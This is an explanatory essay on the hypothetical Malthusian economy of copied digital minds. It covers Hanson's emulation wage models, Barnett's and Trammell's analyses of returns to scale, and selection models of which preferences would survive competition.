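# Malthusian Competition Among Digital Minds as a Permanent Future

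## What a Malthusian economy of digital minds is

A Malthusian economy of digital minds is a hypothetical future in which minds run as software, copy themselves freely and multiply until a typical mind earns just enough to pay for the computer it runs on. The name comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short and misery checks its growth. The economist Robin Hanson applied the argument to software minds in 1994. Since then people have disputed whether such an economy would arise, what it would do to the minds living in it, and whether it would ever end.

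Hanson's example was a contract lawyer. Suppose she runs as a program that can be copied in a few minutes, and each copy has all her training, so it can take clients the same afternoon. Suppose also that contract lawyers charge $300 an hour and running one costs $2. An investor can lend a new copy the price of its hardware and expect to be repaid quickly, and the lawyer will agree to the copy if she thinks its life would be worth living on what remains of its earnings. More copies compete for the same clients, so the fee drops to $200, then to $50. The copying stops only when no lawyer will agree to another copy at the going fee. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, pointed out that this can happen even if most lawyers don't want to be copied. A few willing lawyers are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep the fee up, and a large share of all contract lawyers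 could end up as copies of one woman.

### Terms

The lawyer is a *digital mind*, a mind that runs as software, whether or not she is conscious. If technicians made her by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it, she is also an *emulation* (Hanson used "upload" in his early writing and "em" later). Hanson compared making an emulation to moving an old program onto a new machine. The engineers need a good model of each small part of the brain and a map of the connections, but they don't need to understand how the whole brain thinks. An AI built from scratch to do legal work might also be a digital mind, but not an emulation.

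Her *running cost* is the price of her hardware, energy and upkeep, the equivalent of food and shelter for a human. It could be very low. Hanson imagined an emulation in a body 7 millimetres tall, thinking about 260 times faster than a human and drawing about 16 watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, her electricity would cost about four cents a day, and she would experience each day as about 260 days.

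Her earnings depend on her *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If a city has ten thousand contract lawyers and one more would add $40 an hour of useful work, then in a competitive market they all earn about $40 an hour, because a client can replace any of them with the newcomer. Marginal product tends to fall as workers multiply when they share a *fixed factor*, an input that investment cannot increase. For Malthus this was land. A second ploughman on the same field adds less grain than the first did. Digital minds would also face a fixed factor in the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even though factories can build more computers for them.

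Together, these produce a *Malthusian equilibrium*, in which population has grown until the marginal worker earns only enough to continue existing. If running a copy costs $2 an hour, the wage settles at $2, because at $3 somebody would have a reason to make another copy, and at $1 some copies would be unable to pay for their hardware and would shut down.

*Selection* is the change in a population that occurs when some types copy themselves or gather wealth faster than others. Suppose there are two lawyers. One spends all her spare money on new copies of herself and doubles her numbers each month. The other spends part of her income on music and doubles every two months. After a year the first has 4,096 copies and the second has 64, about 1.5% of the total, even though nobody attacked the music lover or changed her mind. Her taste for music is a *non-competitive value*, an aim that uses resources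 without helping its holder to multiply or gain wealth.

A world is *multipolar* when it has many independent centres of power, such as today's states, and none can impose rules on all the others. Its opposite is a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives as examples a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine far stronger than everyone else, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a shared moral code that enforces itself.

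Finally, an *absorbing state* is one that a system never leaves once it enters. A gambler who has lost everything and cannot borrow is in an absorbing state. Farming societies before the industrial revolution often lived close to subsistence, but some of them escaped, so that condition was not an absorbing state.

### Four claims

The bleak forecast that people draw from these ideas bundles four claims together:

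1. Free copying drives wages down to running cost.
2. Selection then removes non-competitive values, perhaps including consciousness.
3. The result is bad.
4. The result is permanent.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Wages could stay at running cost for a long time without anybody's values changing, because selection needs variation, and Bostrom grants that error-checking could make every copy identical to its original. He doubts that this would be enough, since minds keep learning after they are copied and some people already have the preferences that would win. Leisure might also survive selection. If a lawyer drafts better contracts on Monday after a free weekend, the weekend is part of her running cost, and Hanson expected selection to remove only the "frills" that do not contribute their share to long-term productivity.

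Even if selection removes everything unprofitable, whether that is bad remains an open question. Hanson thought the copies' poverty would not be bad from their own point of view. He reasoned that an original who agrees to many copies shows that she prefers many poorer selves to one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. Even a bad outcome might not be permanent. Hanson expected the era of emulations to end once AI built from scratch could compete on cost, or once people learned to redesign minds substantially.

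The claim about wages partly depends on the claim about selection, though the list presents them separately. Copying alone pushes pay down to the lowest wage that some capable copier will accept, and Hanson thought few people who would make productive emulations would now work for bare subsistence. For pay to fall from that wage to running cost, selection must also favour minds that will work for less. So anyone who doubts that values would shift also has a reason to doubt the strong form of the wage claim.

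The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Economists can model wages and compare the models with the prices of AI labour. Selection can be studied through models, living species, and experiments in which AI agents compete. Measurement can't settle whether a crowded and hard-working world is a bad one, so that dispute depends on thought experiments and moral argument. Permanence is the hardest to get evidence about because it concerns the whole future, and the case for it depends on guesses about whether technology will stop changing and whether anyone could ever gain the power to end the competition. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

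### How the idea developed

Malthus argued that if food production grows by a constant amount each year while population grows by a constant percentage, population must eventually catch up with the food supply. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome accepts that logic but rejects its premises. Malthus was watching the start of the demographic transition, when death rates drop before birth rates do, and he assumed the resulting rapid growth would continue forever. Instead, the growth slows, and forecasters expect world population to peak this century at around 10.5 billion, a number that farmers can already feed. Before industry, populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better farming method usually came along before they reached the limit of their food supply.

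Bostrom replies that both of these escapes depend on facts about human beings. People in rich countries want fewer children than they could support, and a child takes about 15 years to mature. A copied mind has no childhood, and a population of such minds could double in days. Even for humans the escapes may be temporary. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman, and Bostrom (2009) argued that if present conditions somehow stayed fixed, Malthus would eventually turn out to be right. The best reason to take the subject seriously despite Malthus's poor record is that copying would remove the conditions that proved him wrong.

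Hanson's 1994 paper added copying, and with it the idea that Darwinian selection on values, too slow to matter in modern human history, would become fast again. He assumed that emulations would arrive before human-level AI. Ten years later, Bostrom suggested that selection could eliminate play and even consciousness. He was arguing against the belief that evolution leads somewhere good, not predicting that this loss would happen. Chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the argument to all kinds of digital minds and to the humans living beside them. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*, the chapter describes human wages falling to about the price of a machine substitute, possibly below what a human needs to live.

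Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) treated the Malthusian economy as one case of a much more general pattern, the multipolar trap, in which each competitor can get ahead by giving up something they all value. Those who give it up prosper and the rest die out, until nobody has an advantage and the valued thing is gone. Alexander's example is an island of rats that have plenty to eat and time to make art, until they breed so much that food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its young die. After enough generations no rat makes art, although no rat intended this. Alexander saw the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and cancer.

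Alexander listed four things that currently hold such traps back. Surplus wealth lets people do unprofitable things and survive. Human bodies have limits, so exhausted slaves produce less and a pregnancy takes nine months. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. People also coordinate through laws and customs backed by some force. Alexander argued that technology erodes the first three, and that coordination within one community will not protect it from outside rivals. He hoped for a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was strong enough to end the competition, which would make it a singleton. In a passage that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints, he wrote that many possible futures converge on an economy of this kind with nobody left to enjoy it, but that he found singleton scenarios more probable.

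Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is a long reply arguing that Alexander is too pessimistic. It argues that he assumes wholly selfish behaviour, and that niceness can win if people are, say, only 95% selfish. That may be right about people, but Alexander's rats lost their art because the artists left fewer descendants, not because the rats were selfish. A little generosity would therefore save the artists only if generous rats could also hold back the foraging sect.

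In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described an emulation economy in detail, including how fast its workers would think and how its cities would look. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Assadi used the neutral term *evolutionary future* for any world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and asked which conditions could prevent one. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge challenged the claim that competition leads to the loss of values. He argued that harsh competition produced human values because groups that cooperate beat those that do not, and that a crowded world of AIs might produce similar values again.

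### Neighbouring scenarios

Takeover by a single AI is close to the opposite of this future. In a Malthusian economy no one's goals decide the outcome, and every participant might dislike where things are heading, whereas after a takeover one system's goals would decide everything. Someone who fears takeover wants to stop any one system from gaining control of the world, while Bostrom argued that only a singleton could steer evolution away from the bad outcome of Malthusian competition.

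A Malthusian economy of digital minds would be enormous and contain more minds than ever before, so it would not be extinction in the usual sense. Bostrom distinguished two ways that minds with non-competitive values could lose. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because so many resources would go to other uses. The scenario would be closest to extinction if selection removed consciousness, because the economy would then continue with nobody in it to benefit.

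Mass unemployment among humans is a separate matter. If machines do all the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, so humans who hold shares could be very rich without a job. Hanson expected this to be possible for most people who never became emulations, provided they spread their savings widely before their wages collapsed. Bostrom described a gloomier future in which most humans scrape by on small savings and cannot afford the advanced medicine on sale. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* objects that humans with some capital would do quite well unless they lost their property or multiplied too fast themselves. The objection seems sound, though it relies heavily on property law protecting their wealth for a long time. Either way, rich human shareholders are compatible with a Malthusian equilibrium among the digital minds who work for them, and the dividends would come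 from the labour of copies who earn only their running cost.

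## Economic models: why free copying pushes wages down to running costs

### The copying rule

The fall in wages begins with one mind's decision to be copied. In Hanson's 1994 version, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer. The original will keep her house, spouse and job, while the copy will start with nothing. She agrees if she estimates that the copy's earnings, plus interest on any money she chooses to give it, would exceed the lowest income that would make its life worth living.

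She might enjoy the company of copies so like herself, or resent the extra competition for clients. These feelings raise or lower the lowest expected wage at which she will make a copy, and that one number summarizes all her reasons.

The lawyer doesn't need savings to copy herself, because a lender can buy the hardware. Suppose the fee is $50 an hour and the lawyer's minimum is $3, including the $2 it costs to run a copy. A new copy can pay the lender up to $47 an hour and still have a life she considers worth living. Hanson thought these deals might look more like joint investments than loans, with the lender sharing the risk that the copy finds no work.

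Suppose one lawyer and her copies will work for $3 an hour, while most of her colleagues have a minimum of about $30. The colleagues stop copying themselves when the fee falls to $30, but she carries on, and each new copy lowers the fee further. Her colleagues then have to accept less or leave the trade. Wages can also fall in a trade where no existing member would work for so little. If accountants earn $40 an hour, a lender can pay to retrain a copy of the $3 lawyer as an accountant, as long as the gap between $40 and $3 repays the cost of training.

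Hanson described two limits at which copying could stop. At the values limit, no capable mind thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At the subsistence limit, a further cut in living standards would reduce a mind's output so much that the mind couldn't earn enough to pay for even the lower standard. Wages equal running costs in the strict sense only at the subsistence limit.

Hanson (2016) estimated in *The Age of Em* that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. At the top of that range, a mind who earns $8 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run could cover her costs with a quarter of her earnings, although Hanson expected such minds to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day.

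He also expected the extra pay for talent to disappear, in an argument that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his 2016 review for Econlib. Firms today hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise would because lawyers cost more than janitors. When a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as anybody else, lawyers no longer cost more, so firms hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### Free entry and the fixed factor

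People often confuse two results. The first is that free entry makes the wage equal to running cost. The second is that population growth itself can drive the wage down when a factor of production is in fixed supply.

Free entry, meaning that anybody may add another mind when it pays, makes a digital mind's wage equal to the cost of running it, but both could be high. Suppose computers are so useful for designing medicines that an hour on one rents for $100. A copied lawyer must then earn $100 an hour or give up her hardware, and she has nothing left after paying for it. A human lawyer who does the same work also earns $100 an hour but needs only a few dollars of that for food. If the rent on computers later drops to $1, both their wages drop to $1, which is too little to cover his food, even though crowding has not increased.

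When digital minds depend on a resource in fixed supply, each extra mind adds less output than the one before. Suppose a population of them runs on the sunlight that falls on one valley. With L minds, output is 200 times the square root of L, so an extra mind adds about 100 divided by the square root of L. Each mind costs 1 to run. When there are 100 minds, one more adds 10, so copying is very profitable. At 2,500 minds, one more adds 2. At 10,000, one more adds only 1, and copying stops. Total output is then 20,000. The minds earn 10,000 of this, all of which goes to their running costs, and the valley's owner collects the other 10,000 as rent.

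Engineers then double productivity, so that output is 400 times the square root of L. With 10,000 minds the wage would rise to 2, but at that wage copying resumes and continues until there are 40,000 minds and the wage is back at 1. Output is now 80,000, of which the minds earn 40,000, still 1 each, and the owner's rent has risen from 10,000 to 40,000. If the engineers had halved running costs instead, the population would also have reached 40,000, but with a wage of one half and a rent of 20,000. Either improvement leads to more minds and more rent, with wages still equal to running costs.

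Without the valley, if each mind adds 2 to output no matter how many there are, copying never lowers what a worker can produce. Digital minds might still keep nothing, because they bid against each other for hardware until its rent takes the whole 2. A human who can live on less than 2 would still earn enough to live on.

In the basic model of economist Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, which has one kind of labour and one kind of capital, full automation reliably lowers wages only if two conditions both hold. Machines must be close to perfect substitutes for workers, and the economy must have decreasing returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers and machines produce less than twice as much. With constant returns, where doubling both doubles output, wages can stay level or rise. He thinks the usual intuition, that no one would hire a person if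 a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour, overlooks the role of decreasing returns. If a kilowatt-hour can do a lawyer's work, the owner of the power plant can charge a lot for it, and the lawyer's fee need not fall.

A fixed factor is the surest way to low human wages, but Trammell found that wages can also fall under constant returns. Capital can work alone, as in robot factories, or alongside people, as tools. If the factories improve much faster than the tools, investors move their money out of the tools, and workers become less productive because they have less equipment.

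Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI, although particular trades can. If wages fell below their old level, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce exactly as they did before, and earn their old wages. The move would raise total output, which is impossible if a competitive economy already arranges its workers as productively as it can. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because the AI economy can outbid it for them. Restrepo expects this to have only a limited effect, since AI would also help to supply more of both.

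So the economists disagree mostly about how much natural resources will matter. Resources seem to matter little at present. Trammell's essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), puts mining at 1.2% of American GDP, and he regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation for economies not too far from today's. A Malthusian would reply that a world with a million times as many minds is too different from today's for that approximation to hold.

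### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put free entry into a standard growth model to see how fast wages would move. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson changed the textbook version by setting L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines clever enough to replace humans.

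Investors decide how many machine workers there are. The owner of a computer can run ordinary software on it or run a machine worker, and she picks whichever pays more. As owners switch to the better-paid use, its returns drop, until labour and computers earn the same. That return must cover the interest on the computer's price plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper:

wage = return on a computer = P × (interest rate + rate at which P is falling)

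where P is the price of a computer. Suppose P is $1,000, interest is 5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a fall of about 35% a year. The computer has to earn about $400 a year. Two years later an equally good one costs $500 and has to earn only $200. The wage of a machine worker halves over that time, and so does the wage of any human she could replace. This is the free-entry result with a falling running cost.

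Hanson then compared growth with and without machine workers. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with the human population growing by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Without machine workers, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

so output doubles every 16 years. With them, labour's 0.25 no longer depends on slow human births. It joins the computers' 0.02, and growth becomes

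(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

so output doubles every 18 months. The number of workers grows even faster, more than doubling each year, which is why output per worker falls while total output soars.

Income per human can still rise, because humans can own capital. If they keep a constant fraction of the world's capital, their income from it grows with total output, while the human population grows by only 1.5% a year. On Hanson's figures, after ten years wages have fallen to about a thirtieth of their starting level, and income per human from capital has risen more than 75-fold.

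The model can also explain why two centuries of machinery raised wages. Hanson assumes that humans' advantage over machines varies from job to job. Machines take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and by doing them well they make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore rise for a long time, until few human jobs remain. The switch from rising to falling wages could come quickly. Machines would go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if humans' advantage were three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halved every two years, and output per human grew by 22% a year.

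A more recent model, in Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), gives the same link between wages and the price of machines. It assumes that people have to build the AI, and it divides workers into those who build it, those it replaces, and those who use it. The wages of replaced workers fall with the price of AI, regardless of how many such workers there are. The builders' wages grow faster than GDP, but this advantage would last only until AI can build AI, which the model leaves out.

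Hanson's growth rates are less reliable than his account of wages, because they depend on his assumption that computer prices will halve every two years indefinitely. He defended the speed of growth partly by citing his own projection from historical trends, but its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. The wage result depends only on free entry and interchangeable workers. But the model sets no lower limit on running costs and leaves out land, so we can't use it to work out where the process ends.

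### Barnett's argument from returns to scale

Barnett (2025) brings land back into the argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and new ones.

He begins with the case for constant returns. Imagine a second Earth with the same workers, machines and land. Two Earths would produce twice as much as one, so doubling everything doubles output and leaves wages alone. But investors can't double everything. They can build more machines and run more AGIs, but the land stays where it is. With land W included, output is

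Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

and if W never changes, doubling only L and K gives less than double the output. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2. Each doubling of workers and capital then cuts wages by about 13%, and ten doublings cut them to a quarter.

Wages might fall even before land runs short. Barnett notes that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. If AGIs multiply as fast as chips while roads and factories lag behind, there will be too little equipment for all the workers. He gives this argument limited weight because AGIs could also build roads and invent better machines.

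Barnett's long-run case depends on invention slowing down. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since that seems physically impossible, productivity growth must eventually almost stop. Until then, wages may rise because more minds produce more inventions. Afterwards, additional minds only add to crowding, and wages fall to the lowest level at which some kind of worker can keep going. For an AGI, that could be far below the cost of feeding a human. Barnett suggests that food prices might rise as AGIs bid for the land and energy that farms use.

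He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These numbers are his own judgement rather than the output of a model, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer humans, and managers who don't trust AI with important decisions. They are forecasts of wages, not welfare, and he expects that most people could live well on investments, government support and charity.

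Barnett agrees with the many economists who reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, but says that this guarantees a job, not a decent wage. Suppose an AGI can draft ten contracts or translate five documents in an hour, while a human can draft or translate only one. The AGI gives up two contracts for each translation and the human gives up only one, so both gain if the human translates and they trade. But if an hour of the AGI's time costs ten cents, each of its translations costs two cents, so the human, who translates one document an hour, earns two cents an hour. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, makes the same point about horses, which still have a comparative advantage over humans in some things even though the combustion engine ruined the market for them.

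### Where the premises might fail

Wages might not fall if productivity grows faster than the number of digital minds. Human wages escaped the Malthusian pattern this way in the industrial era, but it would be much harder with digital minds. In the valley example, productivity must rise by 41% every time the population doubles to keep wages constant. If capital grows along with the minds, as in Barnett's version with the numbers above, 15% is enough. Human populations take decades to double, so productivity could easily grow 15% in that time. If digital minds doubled every year, productivity would have to grow 15% a year. That would be extraordinary, though perhaps possible for a while, since the new minds would include scientists. The speed at which factories can build hardware would also limit population growth.

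Present-day data favour the optimists. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of output is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrial countries they studied, so more automation should raise wages. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. But their proof assumes constant returns, and automation raises wages only while labour's share is above the wage-maximising level. Full automation would push it far below that level.

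*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, models a race between automation and capital accumulation. According to Korinek's summary, in the scenario where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, while growth reaches 18% a year. If machines can never do some tasks, wages can collapse in a burst of automation and then recover as capital builds up. Trammell disputes how low wages end up after full automation, arguing that the result depends on an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy to hold constant. He says he confirmed this with Korinek's help.

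Customers might insist on human workers for some services. Trammell's Forethought essay shows that even a mild preference for humans could have a large effect. Once everybody has more machine-made goods than they can enjoy, another doubling of those goods is worth less than one more concert by a human, so spending shifts towards concerts. In principle, wages could become nearly all of national income. Trammell doubts they will, because land and historic artefacts will also be scarce, human performances take up time that people could spend on something better, and inventors keep creating new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend their wealth on songs, but people later invented cars and smartphones to spend it on.

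Some work might also stay human because it takes machines a lot of computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks of this kind to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep them for a long time, or forever if computing power stops growing. All this protects humans but not digital minds, so human violinists could earn a fortune while a trillion copied accountants earn only their running costs.

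Copies might restrict their own numbers. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise the decision, so that no member could copy herself freely. In the valley, the minds as a group would do best to stop at 2,500. Each would then earn 2, twice her running cost, and the owner's rent would drop from 10,000 to 5,000. But any mind who secretly made another copy could keep nearly everything the copy earned above its running cost, and the owner would be willing to finance outsiders. A family is safer if nobody else has its skill, because it is then like the monopoly seller of AI in Jackson and Kanik's model, who restricts supply and keeps the price up. The monopoly also slows the fall in the wages of the humans whom AI replaces, but it lowers total output. Enforcing such a limit across a whole economy would depend on coordination.

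Training costs keep prices above running cost for a different reason. Somebody has to pay for the lawyer's education, so her copies must charge enough to recover that cost, much as software companies do. The premium can be tiny if there are many copies. If her training costs $1 million and she has a million copies, each has to recover one dollar. A premium of any size repays the investor who funded the training, so the copy gets none of it to spend on leisure.

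A minimum wage would be hard to enforce. If a government set the wage in the valley at 2, employers would want only 2,500 minds, and those with jobs would be comfortable. But minds without jobs would have good reason to offer employers secret rebates or longer hours. Employers could also evade the law by running minds faster. Hanson estimated that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. An employer facing a minimum of $4 an hour could therefore take a mind that costs $2 an hour to run, double its speed, get two hours of work from each hour on the clock, and spend the whole $4 on hardware. To prevent this, the law would have to set pay per unit of computation or per subjective hour, and inspectors would have to measure the computation or subjective time.

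Finally, even if most minds refused to work for so little, employers could copy the exceptions. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan asks why they would copy anyone except humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He was criticizing *The Age of Em* for making its emulations too much like ordinary people, but his point strengthens the book's wage forecast. A developer building AI from scratch would not need to search for willing workers if she could train the AI to be willing.

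### Who receives the surplus

An economy can be rich even when wages only cover running costs. In the valley, half of all output goes to the owner. In Restrepo's model, nearly everything goes to the owners of computers. He values a worker at the computing power needed to replace her. By his figures, ten billion brains at 10^18 operations a second come to 10^28, while physics might eventually allow computers to reach 10^54. Even if all those people kept their jobs at good wages, their share of income would be close to zero.

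Whether the money goes to landowners or to owners of computers depends on what stays scarce. Korinek separates factors that industry can reproduce from those it can't. A leading AI chip cost about $60,000 when he wrote, but he is certain that the same computing power will become much cheaper. The supply of land, energy and raw materials is harder to increase. Song (2026) argues in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that cheap AI need not enrich landowners. If AI services become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, their spending on AI halves, and they use the savings to bid up land rents. If they buy twenty times as many, their spending on AI doubles and land rents fall.

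Song also shows that a fixed stock of chips need not earn much. In his simulations, when demand is fixed and technology makes each chip more productive, the rent on chips drops almost to nothing. It persists only if the chips' output has a hard limit and demand keeps reaching it. But his model has no copying. An economy that turns cheap computation into more minds, each of whom needs energy and somewhere to run, seems likelier than most to keep reaching its limits.

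Few people own these things today. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 25% of Americans have no wealth, and 42% own no shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at a Gini of about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

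Caplan writes on Econlib that humans will consume far more than subsistence because they will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. He is right about humans on average, but hardly anyone may be close to that average. Redistribution could fix this, and there would be plenty to redistribute. However, Hanson pointed out that taxing copies to compensate the humans they replaced would, measured per copy, take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

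Digital minds could own capital too, and a mind whose wage covers only her running cost could still live well on the income from it. But copying a mind does not copy her capital. If a lawyer with $1 million makes 999 copies and divides the money equally, each of the 1,000 has $1,000. If she keeps it all, the copies have only their wages to live on. Trammell and Patel argue that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to whichever of the initially wealthy save the most and invest for the highest long-run return.

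## Selection models: which preferences survive competition

### What selection needs

How far wages fall below what today's minds would accept depends on what kinds of minds come to fill the population. Selection can change the mix under three conditions: the minds differ from each other, copies resemble their originals, and the differences affect how fast a mind multiplies or gains wealth. For each type of mind,

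yearly change in its share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

Selection raises the average growth rate each year by roughly the variance of the growth rates, a measure of how widely they differ. If half the world's wealth grows at 10% a year and half at 9%, the average rises by about 0.002 percentage points in the first year. If all wealth grows at the same rate, the variance is zero and selection has no effect, however hard everyone competes.

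Copying makes inheritance nearly perfect, so a workaholic's copy is also a workaholic, though a workaholic's child may not be. Hanson therefore expected ideas picked up from other people to interfere with selection less among emulations than among humans.

But exact copying also removes the random errors that supply living species with new variation. At first this hardly matters, because the scanned people already differ. If one mind in a million belongs to a type that doubles every month, and all the others double every two months, the rare type makes up half the population after 40 months, even without mutation. Once the fastest-growing of the original types has taken over, selection can go no faster than new differences appear. Hanson thought these would come from minds changing as they aged or adapted to extreme conditions, and from members of million-copy families trying hard to be unlike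 each other. Investors could speed up selection by looking for the capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. An unscrupulous investor might even alter minds with the software equivalent of drugs or torture, and rerun each experiment from the same saved state. Hanson didn't advocate this, and suspected that human values are varied enough to make it unnecessary.

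The winning type also needs time to spread before circumstances change. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only if wars keep changing. Modern technology changes too quickly for any one set of practices to take over, and he expects selection to become strong again if technological change slows. Among digital minds, this could happen without a slowdown, because a population that doubles in months can take over between major inventions.

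### The preferences that fill the land

In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), Hansson and Stuart asked what people would want if selection ran its full course. They modeled a "golden-age" economy, one that has settled into steady growth, and let population size adjust to the available resources. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness under those resource limits, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

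Competition favors those who save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain forever. For example, a village's long-run harvest might be proportional to the square root of the share it sets aside for seed, tools and ditches. If the villagers save 10%, they harvest 100 and eat 90. If they save a third, they harvest 183 and eat 122. If they save 60%, they harvest 245 but eat only 98. When food limits the population, the village that saves a third can raise the most people, and villages that save less or more lose ground to it.

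Hansson and Stuart found that people with these preferences act as if they were adding up the well-being per head of the present generation and all future ones, without discounting later generations. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that the discount rate in such an economy would then equal the long-run growth rate of its population. Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to estimate this rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. They also argued that harsh environments select for a stronger taste for work and saving, and suggested that this might explain why regions with cold winters escaped the Malthusian condition first.

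The evidence on saving doesn't fit the model very well. Collins points out that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule rate, though some Asian countries come closer. Perhaps risks that hit everyone at once change which saving rate wins, or perhaps selection on human thrift is too slow to have caught up with modern conditions. If the second explanation is right, the model would still apply to digital minds, who could go through thousands of generations in one human generation.

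### The long-run return of a copy lineage

Hanson cited this paper in 1994 when he forecast the values of emulations. He reasoned that because an emulation can buy a copy outright, selection should favour whichever values give a lineage of copies the greatest long-run financial return. The lineage can invest in new copies, new skills or leisure, but selection should favour each only as far as it adds to that return.

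By this test, leisure is a "frill" only if it doesn't pay for itself. Suppose a mind produces work worth $50 in a ten-hour day, $54 in twelve hours, and only $52 in fourteen, because she makes mistakes when tired. The twelve-hour version wins, and she keeps the other twelve hours for sleep, friends and music, as long as nothing cheaper restores her as well. A thirteenth hour of rest would be a frill. Hanson also noted that minds compete on pay per unit of work, so a mind who works short hours very well is at no disadvantage.

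A lineage can lose by copying itself too little or too much. Lineages that are reluctant to copy themselves end up with a small share of both population and wealth. Those that make copies just because they like having many of themselves are more numerous for a while. But if each new copy returns 5% on its cost while retraining an existing one returns 10%, they are choosing the worse investment, and patient rivals will eventually be able to buy more copies than they can. Children would be a poor investment too, since adult copies could offer fresh perspectives much more cheaply. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change.

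Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a new copy costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of earning $20,000 on a speculative project. If the project fails, the copy can't pay for her hardware and the owner evicts her, which ends her life. A hundred such copies cost $100,000, and on average they bring in $200,000 and ninety of them are evicted. Many people would refuse to make copies on these terms. Others might think of eviction as losing the memory of a party where they drank too much, since the rest of the lineage remembers everything up to the moment of copying. Hanson expected the second group to outcompete the first. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* extends the idea to groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

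Willingness to die is different from a general love of risk. The hundred projects are a good bet because they fail independently. If a lineage stakes everything each year on a single venture that triples its money or loses it all with equal odds, its expected wealth grows by 50% a year, but its chance of lasting ten years is about one in a thousand. If it staked a quarter of its wealth each time, it would typically grow by about 6% a year and never go broke. So selection should produce minds that are willing to risk their individual lives but cautious about anything that could ruin the whole lineage. Hanson made a version of this point in a footnote, writing that selected values should be roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods. A mind with such values cares about percentage changes in wealth and regards total ruin as infinitely bad.

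### Two ways of being outcompeted

A small difference in spending can have a huge effect if it lasts long enough. Take two lineages that start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its return on leisure, so its wealth grows by 9%. After t years the ratio between them is

(1.10 ÷ 1.09)^t

The leisured lineage holds 29% of total wealth after a century, 9% after 250 years and about 1% after 500. Over those 500 years, though, its own wealth and its spending on leisure both grow by a factor of about five billion billion.

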